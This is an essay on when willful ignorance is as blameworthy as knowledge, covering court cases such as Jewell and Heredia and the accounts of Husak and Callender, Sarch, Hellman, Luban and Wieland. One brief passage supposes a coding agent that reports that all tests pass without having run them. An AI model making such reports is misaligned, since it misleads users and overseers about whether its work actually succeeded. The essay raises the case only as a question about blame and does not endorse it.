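# When willful ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge: accounts based on motive and accounts based on reasons

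## Willful ignorance and the question of equal blame

A person is willfully ignorant when he suspects something that would make his act wrong, could easily find out whether it is true, and chooses not to. Criminal courts, which also call this "willful blindness" or "deliberate ignorance", often treat him as if he had known. In the leading American case, a man named Jewell drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. The philosophers Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), recount his testimony that a stranger had paid him $100 to drive the car and that he was not actually aware it held contraband.

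In *Objections to Jewell*, defence lawyers in a later border case wanted to show how little their client resembled Jewell. They described how a stranger called Ray offered Jewell and a companion marijuana, which both men declined, and then asked whether they would drive his car back to Los Angeles. The companion refused, later testifying that it "didn't sound right" to him, but Jewell took the car.

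In *United States v. Jewell*, Judge Browning (1976) wrote for the majority of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit that the jury could read the evidence in two ways. Jewell might have known about the marijuana and lied. Or he might have been truthful in denying that he knew, but have known of the compartment and of facts that pointed to marijuana inside it, and avoided making sure in order to escape responsibility if someone found the load. His lawyers asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it must find that he knew. The judge refused and instead told the jurors that the government could meet its burden by proving, beyond a reasonable doubt, that if Jewell was not actually aware of the marijuana, his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to disregard what was in the car and to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction, with four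 judges dissenting.

### One courier, four states of mind

We can compare cases that involve the same courier, car and load of marijuana, and differ only in what the courier believes and what he does about it. The incriminating fact, which makes the drive a crime, is that the car contains marijuana.

In one version, the courier opens the compartment, sees the packages and drives on. He acts with knowledge, which in criminal law, according to the legal philosopher Sarch (2019) in *Criminally Ignorant*, means a true belief held with practical certainty. In a second version, the same odd errand and the same stranger make him suspect drugs, but he is willfully ignorant because he decides not to open the compartment, although the latch is within reach. In a third, the compartment is welded shut and the stranger has driven off before the courier grows suspicious, so he has no way to check. He is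 reckless if he sets out anyway, because he is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that the incriminating fact is true. In a fourth, he is negligent because he never thinks of drugs, although any reasonable person in his place would have.

Someone who is willfully ignorant is always reckless too, since he is aware of the risk and runs it. Unlike someone who is merely reckless, he has also decided against a check that he could have made. If a courier meant to look inside a package but a phone call distracted him, Sarch would call his ignorance inadvertent or negligent. It must also be fair to expect the person to make the check. Husak and Callender limit it to reliable, quick and ordinary measures, so nobody becomes willfully ignorant by failing to send a powder to a laboratory. They also require that the person stay ignorant in order to keep a defence in case of arrest, a condition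 that many courts and writers reject.

Such a courier sometimes does know what he is carrying, because the facts that put him off looking can be evidence enough. But his refusal to look adds nothing to that evidence, as an example from Husak and Callender shows. Smith finds a gem and correctly believes that it is a diamond, but he has too little evidence to know it and no jeweller to ask. Jones has the same belief about his gem on the same evidence. He also has a ruby to hand and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but he doesn't do the test because he does not want the answer. If Smith does not know that he has a diamond, then neither does Jones, even though only Jones's ignorance is willful.

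### Why courts reach beyond knowledge, and in what words

Ignorance of the facts usually excuses. Sarch gives the example of someone who punches what he sincerely believes is a pillow but is actually a person. He may well escape conviction for assault. Many crimes specifically require knowledge. The federal drug statute in Jewell's case applied to people who possessed drugs "knowingly or intentionally", so it would seem not to cover a courier who only suspected he was carrying drugs.

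Browning thought that this reading would hand drug traffickers a defence and that they would make the most of it. Many of the people who carry drugs can truthfully swear that they have no positive knowledge of the load. A jury could then convict them only by misjudging their honesty or by disregarding the law. He offered two justifications for the wider reading. One was about language: people ordinarily say that they "know" things of which they are less than absolutely certain. The other was about blame, and it is the one on which philosophers have concentrated: "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable". (Culpability is the amount of blame that a person deserves for an act.)

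Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the same court, wrote the dissent. He argued that when a legislature has required knowledge, judges may not substitute another state of mind, even one they consider equally blameworthy. That objection concerns who may widen a statute, so it would stand even if everyone agreed about the blame. Kennedy also objected that the trial judge's instruction mentioned a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth but left out any level of suspicion. He thought it therefore failed to protect innocent people, such as a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package, and who forms a conscious purpose to take it home without learning what is inside.

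Kennedy's preferred safeguard came from the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute drew up for legislatures to adopt or adapt. Under its section 2.02(7), a person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The drafters explain in their commentary that they had willful blindness in mind. They dealt with it by widening the definition of knowledge to include the person who avoids finding out.

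The Supreme Court gave the doctrine its best-known wording in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check whether it could sell the product without infringing a patent, but did not tell him that the design was a copy, and he failed to find SEB's patent. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that the federal appeals courts agreed on two requirements. The defendant must himself have thought the fact highly probable, and he must have taken "deliberate actions" to keep from finding out. Alito wrote that a person who meets both can almost be said to have actually known the fact. Mere indifference to a known risk does not meet this standard.

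Alito could think of no motive for Pentalpha's silence toward the attorney except a wish to be able to deny knowledge later. He treated that wish as evidence that Pentalpha had deliberately avoided the truth, not as a third requirement. His demand for deliberate "actions" is harder to apply to a courier, who can stay ignorant just by leaving a latch closed. Sarch's definition is easier to apply here because it covers anyone who deliberately fails to take reasonably available steps to learn more. Under *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the current model instruction in the Ninth Circuit, which decided *Jewell*, the jury must decide whether the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and "deliberately avoided learning the truth". Jurors cannot find knowledge on this basis if the defendant actually believed the opposite or was simply negligent, careless or foolish.

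### What is wrong with "high probability"

The phrase "high probability" keeps willful ignorance close to knowledge and protects Kennedy's child, but Husak and Callender think it draws the line in the wrong place. In their example, a foreigner approaches two American tourists who are about to fly home and offers either of them $100 to deliver a suitcase. They ask what is in it, and he says they don't need to know. If one of them took the suitcase, everybody would call him willfully ignorant. Both decline because they fear the errand is illegal.

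So the foreigner changes the offer. Each tourist will carry one suitcase for $100, and one of the two suitcases is empty, but he will not say which. Both accept, and customs officers find drugs in one of the suitcases. The tourist who carried it did not think it highly probable that he had drugs. Suppose he would have put the chance of drugs at 90 percent if he had known his suitcase was full. With one of the two empty, the chance falls to 45 percent. Husak and Callender then add a third tourist and a second empty suitcase, which on the same assumption lowers the chance to 30 percent. Each of the three now believes that his own suitcase contains no drugs, which under the Model Penal Code is enough to rule out knowledge. Yet the same load of drugs crosses the border, and the tourists deliberately avoided asking which of them had it.

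Husak and Callender conclude that willful ignorance requires a suspicion for which the person has good reason, whatever probability he would assign to it. The child with the package is innocent because he suspects nothing. Sarch agrees that the Code's test is too narrow, but thinks it is also too broad. Suppose a courier thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he is carrying drugs, has no feasible way to investigate, and makes no effort to stay ignorant. Sarch thinks section 2.02(7) would treat him as a knowing smuggler, although he is only reckless.

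Husak and Callender's suitcase examples make a good case that a high probability is not what makes ignorance willful, but they do much less to show that the tourist with one suitcase in three is as blameworthy as someone who has looked inside. Husak and Callender argue from the purpose of the doctrine that anyone who would convict the tourist with the single suitcase is unlikely to change his mind about the tourist with one of two. A defender of the Code could disagree and say that at 30 percent a person is only reckless. Husak and Callender partly support this reply, because they accept that there must be a lower limit somewhere and that a person becomes less culpable as his suspicion weakens.

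### The thesis and its puzzle

That further claim is the equal culpability thesis: acting in willful ignorance is as culpable as doing the same act with knowledge. Some hold that this is always true, others that it is true only under specified conditions. The thesis also depends on which knowing wrongdoer is used for comparison. Sarch shows that it sets the bar absurdly low to require only that a willfully ignorant person be as culpable as *somebody* who knowingly commits the crime. He imagines a secretary who knowingly helps with a fraud because her domineering boss bullies her into it. The pressure falls just short of a legal defence, but it leaves her with very little blame. An accountant who is only slightly careless about a crooked client could easily be as culpable as she is, and by that standard a court could convict him of knowingly assisting fraud.

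Sarch's unrestricted version of the thesis compares, roughly, two people who commit the same act, where the crime requires knowledge of some fact *p*. They and their actions are alike in every respect except that one knows *p* and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The thesis holds that the willfully ignorant person is at least as culpable as the one who knows. On Sarch's reading, most federal appeals courts accept this, because they require only suspicion and deliberate avoidance. He treats the thesis as a starting point and argues that courts should apply the willful ignorance doctrine more narrowly to avoid punishing people more than they deserve.

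One courier has seen the marijuana, and the other thinks there is perhaps an even chance that he is carrying it. Ordinarily the second would deserve less blame because, unlike the first, he leaves open the possibility that he is doing nothing wrong. The law ranks recklessness below knowledge for the same reason. A courier with the same suspicion whose compartment is welded shut is merely reckless, and hardly anyone thinks he is as bad as the courier who looked. So if the willfully ignorant courier is as blameworthy as the knowing one, it must be because he chose not to unlatch the compartment. But that choice does no harm of its own, since the marijuana reaches the same buyers whether he looks or not. Sarch asks what about choosing to remain ignorant could raise a person's culpability from recklessness to that of a knowing wrongdoer, and the philosophical literature on the thesis is largely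 a disagreement over the answer.

Dissenting again in *Global-Tech* in 2011, now as a Supreme Court justice, Kennedy doubted that courts should take the thesis for granted. He asked whether a lawyer who knowingly presents false testimony is no more culpable than one who avoids learning that his client, a criminal defendant, is lying when he denies being the shooter. Kennedy suggested that the answer might depend on the person's reasons for remaining blind, or that perhaps only the justification for his conduct matters. Philosophers have developed answers in roughly these two directions.

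Motive-based accounts make equal culpability depend on why the agent stayed ignorant, or on why he acted as he did. The most discussed motive is the wish for deniability. A courier who leaves the compartment shut so that he can later swear he saw nothing has made his ignorance part of the plan, and he can plausibly be seen as no better than a man who looked. A courier who leaves it shut because he fears what the stranger will do if he catches him looking seems different. The federal courts are divided on whether motive matters. Sarch lists decisions in the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits that require a wish to preserve a defence. The Ninth Circuit does not require this, although it lets a judge tell jurors that they may find a failure to investigate not deliberate if it was motivated by safety concerns. One objection to considering motive is that criminal law does not normally do so in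 deciding guilt, so a man who knowingly carries drugs normally commits the same offence even if he does it to pay for his mother's operation.

On reasons-based accounts, whether willful ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge depends on how much weight the agent's conduct gives to the reasons against the act. The knowing courier is aware of those reasons and drives anyway, so he evidently gives them little weight. If the willfully ignorant courier would not lift a latch to find out whether he was about to harm people, he may be giving them just as little, and then his uncertainty does not make him less blameworthy. Sarch holds a reasons-based theory, on which a person is culpable for an action to the extent that it manifests insufficient regard for those interests of others that the law properly protects. The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe even treats the weight an agent gives to others'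 interests as a number. On such accounts, the burden of checking and the size of the possible harm matter directly, while a wish for deniability matters only through what it reveals about the weight.

The line between motive-based and reasons-based accounts is not sharp. Arranging a defence in advance is one of the clearer ways of showing that one cares little about the people one's conduct affects, so the same fact can be used in both kinds of account. Sarch says that his theory could accommodate either side of the dispute over motive, though he thinks it favours leaving motive out when a court decides guilt. Not all of these writers use the labels "motive-based" and "reasons-based"; Sarch writes of "insufficient regard", and lawyers speak of a "motive prong".

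Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user, reports that all tests pass without having run any of them. If some would have failed, is the report as bad as one from an agent that had seen them fail?

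## Staying ignorant in order to keep a defence

One way to answer that question is to ask why the agent did not run the tests. Husak and Callender ask why a human defendant did not investigate. On their account, a courier who leaves the compartment shut is willfully ignorant only if he wants to be able to plead ignorance later.

Hardly anyone talks of "willful ignorance" outside a courtroom, so they start their definition from the purpose for which judges invented the term rather than from ordinary usage. That purpose was to convict people like Jewell, who may not have known what they were carrying, under statutes that require knowledge. They argue that the best definition picks out a state of mind that either is a kind of knowledge or can plausibly pass for its moral equivalent.

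### Four conditions

On their definition, a person is willfully ignorant of an incriminating fact when:

1. he suspects it and has good reason to;
2. he has a reliable, quick and ordinary means of finding out, and is aware that he has it;
3. he does not use it;
4. he consciously desires to stay ignorant so as to avoid blame or liability if someone detects him.

The first condition excludes a paranoid traveller who suspects every suitcase he is handed. The second can be met even by a courier with a locked suitcase and no key, since Husak and Callender point out that he could have asked the person who gave it to him. They are less sure how far a search has to go. Jewell testified that he looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, and found nothing. They say that "perhaps" he also had to search for secret compartments.

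The fourth condition, the deniability motive, is the most important, because someone can meet the other three and still have failed to look out of what Husak and Callender call "mere laziness, stupidity, or the absence of curiosity". Suppose a courier suspects he is carrying marijuana but doesn't check because it is raining and he can't be bothered to get out and lift the latch. On their account he is only reckless. In a footnote, they apply the condition to their own example of Jones, who declines to test his gem with a ruby. They say he is willfully ignorant only if he skips the test in order to avoid blame.

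They argue briefly that without this condition, the lazy and the incurious would count as willfully ignorant, which seems incompatible with the phenomenon they want to describe. This argument will not persuade a reader who thinks the courier in the rain is a good example of willful ignorance.

Two other remarks in the article support the condition. The first is that the motive is the main difference between willful ignorance and recklessness. The second is that a person with the deniability motive has had fair warning. Nobody prepares a defence to a charge that has never occurred to him, so he can hardly complain that he did not know such an offence existed. Husak and Callender think he is even more likely to realise that he is breaking the law than someone who acts knowingly. A courier can know that he has a certain powder in his suitcase without knowing that the powder is illegal.

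It is still unclear why the motive should make someone so much more blameworthy. A courier who has seen the marijuana and wipes his fingerprints off the packages also wants to escape liability, but few people would think that the wiping makes him much worse. If the wish to escape adds so little to his culpability, we need to know why it should raise a merely suspicious courier's culpability from the level of recklessness to that of knowledge. Husak and Callender mention a proposal that might help, by the legal scholar Kenneth Simons, to measure culpability separately by what a person believes and by what he desires. A willfully ignorant person might then score badly on desire, because he is callous about the harm, and better on belief, because he is unsure that there will be any. But the proposal would still need a way to combine the two scores.

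### What they conclude about blame

In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2017), Sarch attributes to Husak, among others, a restricted equal culpability thesis based on the deniability motive. It holds that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge when the person stays ignorant in order to keep a defence. Husak and Callender themselves claim less. When they set out their definition, they say only that such a state of mind is "arguably" knowledge or its moral equivalent, and they recommend suspending judgment on the equal culpability thesis itself.

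Husak and Callender could find only one explicit argument for the thesis that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, in a treatise by Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce. Perkins and Boyce write that no honest person would deliberately avoid the truth for fear of learning that his plan was illegal. Husak and Callender agree, but reply that this shows only that the willfully ignorant person deserves some blame, since dishonest people are not all equally culpable. Showing that two states of mind are equally culpable would require a theory of what makes one state of mind worse than another, and they think nobody has produced an adequate one. They expect that, under such a theory, some willfully ignorant people would be as culpable as those who know, some less and some more, depending on the facts.

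Husak and Callender do give one reason to think that many willfully ignorant defendants are less culpable. Only people with a small part in a criminal scheme have much chance of staying ignorant of it. The typical willfully ignorant defendant is a "mule" who carries drugs for somebody else's profit, and it is hard to imagine the organiser of a smuggling ring not knowing what the ring smuggles. Husak and Callender cite a proposal by the legal scholar Paul Robinson to sort offenders into organisers, managers, participants and supporters, and to punish participants half or two-thirds as severely as organisers and managers. Most mules would count as supporters, because they earn a fixed fee rather than a share of the profits.

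This is a good reason for leniency towards couriers, but it applies equally to a courier who has looked in the compartment, since he earns the same $100. If two couriers differ only in what they know, their minor role reduces the blame that both deserve, but it has no bearing on whether they deserve the same amount.

Like Kennedy in *Jewell*, Husak and Callender deny that courts could convict the willfully ignorant of knowing possession merely because they were as blameworthy as those who know. Many theorists think that an assassin who misses is as culpable as one who hits, since the difference is only luck. Yet no court may convict the assassin who misses of homicide while the statute requires a killing. Husak and Callender argue that courts should likewise respect a statute's requirement of knowledge.

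Husak and Callender would prefer the legislature to create a separate, lesser offence of failing to take reasonable steps to inspect. A willfully ignorant tourist would be guilty of it even if his suitcase contained nothing illegal. They reject the simpler reform of making recklessness sufficient for drug possession, because it would also threaten honest importers. Someone who imports legal goods from a drug-producing country must realise that there may be drugs among them, and Husak and Callender do not want the criminal law to make him search every shipment.

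Husak and Callender's proposal fits awkwardly with the deniability motive. If it is wrong to skip a reasonable inspection, then the courier who skipped one to stay out of the rain also did wrong. Husak and Callender would exempt him because he was only lazy, but laziness doesn't usually excuse someone for failing to do what the law requires.

### The motive in American courts

Three federal appeals courts have required the deniability motive. In *United States v. Willis* (2002), the Eighth Circuit asked whether the defendant had "purposely contrived to avoid learning all of the facts" in order to have a defence if prosecuted. Sarch cites the Tenth Circuit's *Delreal-Ordones* (2000) and the Eleventh Circuit's *Puche* (2003) for the same rule. The Eighth Circuit may have become less strict. In *United States v. Galimah* (2014), as published by FindLaw, it quoted the *Willis* test but left out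 the words about having a defence.

The Ninth Circuit also once leaned toward requiring this motive. Kennedy, who had dissented in *Jewell*, first described the motive as a requirement in another dissent in 1977, and several later panels of the court adopted the requirement with little argument beyond citing him. The court reconsidered the question in *United States v. Heredia* (2007), sitting en banc, with a larger bench of fifteen judges instead of the usual three.

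Carmen Heredia was driving from Nogales to Tucson, Arizona, with her mother, an aunt and her two children when Border Patrol agents stopped the car at a checkpoint. One agent noticed a very strong smell of perfume. Another searched the trunk and found 349.2 pounds of marijuana surrounded by scented dryer sheets, apparently put there to mask the odour.

Heredia testified that she had gone to Nogales with her mother, who had a dentist's appointment, and had borrowed the car from another aunt, Belia, to drive back. She had told an investigator that she noticed a "detergent" smell before they left. Belia said she had spilled fabric softener in the car, but Heredia did not believe her. On the stand she admitted suspecting there were drugs in the car, because her mother was visibly nervous and was carrying a lot of cash although she had no job. But she claimed that she became suspicious only after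 the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over and look.

The trial judge's instruction, like the Ninth Circuit's current model, required deliberate avoidance but no particular motive. Heredia argued on appeal that the motive requirement was needed to protect people who fail to investigate because it would be unsafe or impractical, and that she was one of them.

Ten of the fifteen judges rejected this argument. Judge Kozinski wrote for them that the word "deliberately" already protects such people, because a decision forced on someone by coercion, an emergency or a lack of meaningful choice is not deliberate. He added in a footnote that the doctrine is about whether a person has enough information for the law to treat him as knowing a fact, and that the person's reason for not confirming the fact does not change how much information he has. Motives do not affect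 the other elements of a crime, and Kozinski saw no reason to treat this one differently.

If only the amount of information mattered, as the footnote implies, it would not matter whether someone avoided learning more deliberately. A driver who suspects drugs but cannot open the trunk has the same amount of information as one who suspects drugs and chooses not to open it. The Ninth Circuit would convict only the second, so it must think that something besides information counts.

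It is also hard to say when someone avoids knowledge deliberately. Sarch observes that almost anyone who decides not to investigate is responding to some burden or risk of doing so. If every such pressure made the decision less than deliberate, hardly anyone would be willfully ignorant, so only pressures such as real emergencies and coercion can have that effect. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, complains that courts often do not settle whether a simple failure to inquire is enough for willful blindness. He would narrow the doctrine considerably or, preferably, suspend it until empirical research shows that it can be applied accurately, consistently and fairly.

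### Kleinfeld's defence of the motive

Judge Kleinfeld agreed that Heredia's conviction should stand but wanted future juries to consider motive. He objected that the majority had in effect created a duty to investigate other people's crimes. In one of his examples, FedEx carries so many packages that some must contain drugs, but it does not open them all because that would cost time and money and offend its customers. In another, a man driving his mother, "a child of the sixties", to a Thanksgiving weekend thinks she may have marijuana in her suitcase and puts it in the trunk without searching it. Kleinfeld thought both would be felons under the majority's rule, although neither stays ignorant in order to escape criminal responsibility.

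Kozinski had a good reply about FedEx. The company may be certain that it carries some drugs, but it has no reason to think that any particular package is likely to contain them. He thought the company may properly be held liable if it does not investigate a package that leaks white powder. This reply does not help the son, who suspects one particular suitcase and could easily open it. The majority's rule seems to cover him unless respect for his mother's privacy counts as a lack of meaningful choice. The deniability motive explains much better why most people would not want him treated as a knowing trafficker.

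Requiring proof of the motive might not have saved Heredia, however. Kleinfeld voted to uphold her conviction partly because her lawyer had not asked the trial judge to include the motive in the jury instruction, but he also thought a jury could infer it from the evidence. Heredia suspected that her mother and her mother's boyfriend were involved with drugs, and she knew that she would pass a checkpoint. According to testimony, her husband had opened the trunk at her aunt's house while she was there and could have looked. Even if she could not safely stop on the highway, she could have asked her mother and aunt, who were in the car, whether it contained drugs. Prosecutors can usually prove such a motive only with circumstantial evidence like this, and they use largely the same evidence to prove suspicion and deliberate avoidance. Requiring the motive may therefore protect fewer defendants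 than Kleinfeld hoped.

### People who stay ignorant for profit

Suppose a tax adviser suspects a client of inventing business losses. He doesn't ask for receipts because, if there were none, he would have to drop the client and lose the fee. He never thinks about prosecution. A colleague with a similar client also avoids asking, but does so to be able to say later that he had no idea. On Husak and Callender's definition, only the colleague is willfully ignorant. Yet the first adviser seems no better, since he helps with the same kind of fraud on the same suspicion and avoids the truth to keep his fee.

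Sarch uses real cases to make this objection. In *Fiore v. Commissioner* (2013), the United States Tax Court found that a man who had stayed willfully blind to win and keep clients had committed tax fraud. In *Jandro v. Ohio Edison* (1999), the Sixth Circuit referred to an employer who was virtually certain that harm was about to happen and looked the other way to keep a job going. *Fiore* is the more useful example, since someone who is virtually certain of a fact is barely ignorant of it. If people like these can be as culpable as those who know, the deniability motive is not necessary for equal culpability.

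One could claim only that the motive is sufficient, so that everyone who stays ignorant to keep a defence is as culpable as a knowing wrongdoer, and perhaps some other people are too. Sarch finds this unsatisfying because it would no longer be a full account of when willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, since it would not cover the adviser who wanted his fee. He thinks the motive is not sufficient either, because some people who want to keep a defence also have a good reason not to find out.

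### The defence lawyer and the pain doctor

In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2009) assumes that the ordinary drug courier is culpable, then describes two professionals who also keep themselves ignorant but who, she argues, are justified in doing so. One is a criminal defence lawyer who suspects that his client is committing perjury. The other is a pain doctor who suspects that a patient may be lying about her pain.

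The lawyer can meet all four of Husak and Callender's conditions. He has good grounds for his suspicion, and he could press his client for the truth in private. He does not, because a lawyer may not present testimony he knows is false, and he wants to avoid blame by being able to say truthfully that he did not know. But there are also reasons to let him stay ignorant. An accused person needs someone to put his side of the story to the court, and he will be slow to confide in a lawyer who interrogates him like a prosecutor.

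The doctor is a more delicate example. If he prescribes opioids to a woman he knows is faking her pain in order to sell them, he may be guilty of drug trafficking. Suppose instead that he could investigate her but takes her word. According to *Willful Blindness*, an article that discusses the prosecution of doctors, Hellman's justification is that doctors need to trust their vulnerable patients. A doctor who acts purely out of trust does not have the deniability motive, so Husak and Callender would not call him willfully ignorant. He is a problem for their account only if he is also glad of the legal protection, as many doctors probably are. Husak and Callender require a desire to avoid liability but do not say that it must be the only reason, so a doctor with both motives would satisfy their definition.

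Doctors have gone to prison on this basis. *Willful Blindness* cites Ronald McIver, sentenced to thirty years, and William Hurwitz, sentenced to fifty-seven months, after they were found willfully blind to patients who passed their opioids on to others. Drawing the line in the wrong place also affects people who are never in court. Rothstein, Dyche and Irzyk write in *Doctors and Pain Patients Avoid Ruan in the Supreme Court* that physicians' fear of prosecution is a major reason many patients with chronic pain face growing difficulties.

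Hellman also argues, less convincingly, that treating willful ignorance simply as recklessness cannot distinguish her professionals from the courier. Recklessness requires an unjustified risk, so someone who thinks the lawyer and the doctor have good reasons can say that their risks are justified and that they are therefore not reckless. According to Sarch, Hellman acknowledges that defenders of the recklessness view have a response.

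### Hellman's test

Hellman instead holds that contrived ignorance is culpable when the decision to remain ignorant, or to cultivate ignorance, is not itself justified. The courier has no good reason to leave the compartment shut, so his ignorance is culpable. The tax adviser who wants to keep his fee has no good reason either, so Hellman's test covers him even though he never thought about a defence. The lawyer and the doctor have good reasons, so their ignorance is not culpable. The danger of stopping on the highway would justify Heredia in not opening the trunk, but not in failing to ask her mother a question.

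Sarch reads Hellman's test as objective. Blindness is justified if there are good reasons for the person to choose it, whether or not those reasons moved him, which makes the test very different from a motive-based account. Suppose a doctor cares only about his fees and staying out of prison, not about whether his patients are in pain. If his patients are vulnerable people who need a doctor's trust, there is a good reason for him not to investigate them, and his blindness is justified on Hellman's test. Some readers will think this is too lenient. Hellman could reply that the patients need their treatment whatever the doctor's character, and that the criminal law does not usually convict people for doing a permissible thing with a bad motive.

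The objective test does well with family cases. Sarch describes Patty, who helps her son transport a crate and deliberately does not check it for anything illegal, because she wants to preserve their relationship. She meets the broad definition of willful ignorance that many courts use, but Sarch thinks she is less culpable than someone who helps knowingly. Husak and Callender can agree, because she is not trying to keep a defence. Hellman can agree if a parent's wish not to treat her son as a suspect is a good enough reason for not checking. Whether it is good enough presumably depends on what Patty suspects. It might be if she suspects a few cartons of untaxed cigarettes but not if she suspects a bomb, although her motive is the same in both cases.

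The best objection to Hellman is that a choice can be unjustified without being very bad. Sarch accepts that willful ignorance cannot be as culpable as knowledge if the person was justified in staying ignorant, but he denies that the lack of a justification is enough to make the two equal. Suppose that Patty suspects the cigarettes are there but does not look because she is enjoying a television programme. Her reason is too poor to justify her ignorance, but it does not follow that she is as blameworthy as a mother who packed the cigarettes herself. The law treats every reckless person as having taken an unjustified risk, yet it ranks recklessness below knowledge. An unjustified choice not to check adds some blame, but how much depends on how bad that choice was, which Hellman's test does not measure because it sorts choices only into justified and unjustified.

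Sarch acknowledges that Hellman may have meant only to explain when willful ignorance is culpable at all, in which case the objection would not apply to her. But Hellman introduces her argument by saying that willful blindness is a poor substitute for knowledge because a person who deliberately stays ignorant is only sometimes as culpable as one who knows. To say when he is, she would need a way to compare his culpability with that of a person who acts on full information.

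## Whether the agent would have done the same had he known

One way to make that comparison is to imagine the willfully ignorant person with the knowledge he avoided. Suppose the courier who left the compartment shut would have driven on even if he had opened it and seen the marijuana. His ignorance then made no difference to what he did, and it is hard to see why it should greatly affect how blameworthy he is. One rationale Simons gives in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* for treating willful blindness as knowledge is that the person would most likely have gone ahead anyway.

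### Three lawyers who would rather not know

Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes how lawyers preserve deniability by avoiding facts they do not want. A criminal defence lawyer rarely asks his client "Did you do it?" Instead he asks what evidence the client thinks the police or prosecution have, who the witnesses are and who the client has talked to. If the client seems too eager to confess, the lawyer cuts him off, says time is short and tells him to answer only the questions he is asked.

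*Contrived ignorance* (Luban, 2007), a later book chapter, discusses a fraud in which a lawyer's motive is harder to determine. Two businessmen, Goodman and Weissman, forged leases for their computer leasing company and used them as collateral for loans. A law firm that suspected nothing helped them close hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of these loans. After nearly ten years, their accountant discovered the fraud and wrote the firm a detailed warning. But when the accountant's lawyer tried to hand the letter to Joseph Hutner, the firm's lead partner, Hutner did not want to see it and wanted the accountant to take it back. The two clients accounted for more than half of the firm's annual billings.

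Luban thinks Hutner probably reacted instinctively. If so, asking whether he wanted to keep a defence may be of little use, since he may not have had time to form so definite a purpose. We can still ask what he would have done about the clients' next loan if he had read the letter.

Three hypothetical lawyers each refuse such a letter and then close another loan. The schemer wants the fraud to succeed and has told his clients to keep the evidence away from him. The indifferent lawyer wants only his fee and would have closed the loan even if he had read the letter. The frightened lawyer refuses the letter because he would have resigned if he had read it, and resigning would ruin his firm.

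The schemer's ignorance is part of his plan, and he seems at least as bad as a lawyer who knowingly but reluctantly helps with the fraud. Sarch attributes what he calls the counterfactual approach to Luban and the legal scholar Alan Michaels. On this approach, the indifferent lawyer is as culpable as a knowing one, but the frightened lawyer is not, because he would not have helped had he known.

I would not be so quick to let the frightened lawyer off.

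He is better than the indifferent lawyer in one respect, since he would not do some things knowingly. But he resembles someone who takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because he would have to get out of bed if it rang. The tax adviser who stayed ignorant to keep his fee is in the same position, and he seemed no better than his colleague who wanted deniability. Yaffe, too, reaches the opposite verdict about people who would have stopped.

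It is also hard to tell from someone's refusal to look whether he would have done the same had he known. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance*, point out that a rational person seeks information only if it could change his decision, so someone who turns it down may do so because it would have changed nothing. They cite evidence that people reason this way when they judge others, since whether the ignorance was willful affects blame less once experimenters specify what the agent would have done. Yet the frightened lawyer has the strongest reason to refuse the letter, because it would change his decision, while the indifferent lawyer would lose only his deniability by reading it.

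Sarch states the counterfactual approach more exactly by comparing two people, A and A*, who are as alike as possible except that A acts on a suspicion and A* does the same thing with knowledge. A is as culpable as A* if A would have done it with knowledge too and is responsible for lacking that knowledge.

The condition about responsibility excludes the courier whose compartment is welded shut. He might also have driven on after seeing the marijuana, but it is not his fault that he could not look. Without the condition, many merely reckless people would count as equal to knowing wrongdoers. But the condition also implies that willingness to go ahead cannot fully explain the blame of a courier who could have looked, because the man with the welded compartment may be just as willing.

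### Will and Noah

People also avoid the truth for reasons other than a defence or a fee. In *Willful Ignorance*, Wieland (2016) sorts these reasons using four examples from the philosopher Moody-Adams. A torturer gives her methods harmless names, and the head of an investment bank insists on not knowing how it makes its profits. Both want to carry on as before, which Wieland calls forward-looking self-interest. A university administrator refuses to investigate a harassment allegation because she would then have to admit that she failed to prevent it, which is backward-looking self-interest. A mother does not ask how her son can afford to give her expensive presents, because she loves him and does not want to know that he deals drugs. Wieland calls her motive other-interest, though he adds that she might also like the presents.

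In 2019 Wieland proposed that a willfully ignorant wrongdoer is as blameworthy as a knowing one when their motives are equally bad. He used three pairs of cases. In each pair, Will is willfully ignorant and Noah knows what he is doing.

In the tourist case, a friendly-looking stranger offers Will and Noah $2,000 each to deliver a suitcase abroad. Will suspects something is wrong but asks no questions, and tells himself that the suitcase might well contain gifts for the stranger's family. Noah asks and learns that it contains weapons. Both accept the offer. In the conductor case, both work on trains that carry people to Nazi concentration camps. Noah has asked about the passengers, while Will suspects something is wrong with his work but has not asked. In the flyer case, both spend every weekend in a foreign city. Noah knows all about his ecological footprint. Will has heard claims about climate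 change, but he avoids newspapers and does not know whether the claims are true.

Wieland assumes that everyone in these cases acts wrongly and had a reasonable alternative. Neither tourist really needs the money, both conductors could find other jobs, and both flyers could live very well at home. He also distinguishes how much blame a person deserves from how many things they are to blame for. Will may be to blame for more things than Noah, because he is to blame for his ignorance as well as his act, without deserving more blame overall.

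The descriptions leave open why Will does not ask. He might want to keep a defence or protect his way of life. He might be unable to face the truth, or be lazy, or have been confused at the time. Noah's knowledge likewise leaves his attitude open. As a conductor, he might be a Nazi who sees nothing wrong with the transports, or he might tell himself that the camps cannot be that bad. He might know that he is doing wrong but be too weak to quit, or not care, or want to do wrong.

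Wieland concludes that the equal culpability thesis is doubtful as a general claim. A conductor who cannot face the truth seems less blameworthy than one who knows it and does not care. A tourist who carefully preserves a defence by staying ignorant may be more blameworthy than one who knows about the weapons but weakly gives in to the stranger.

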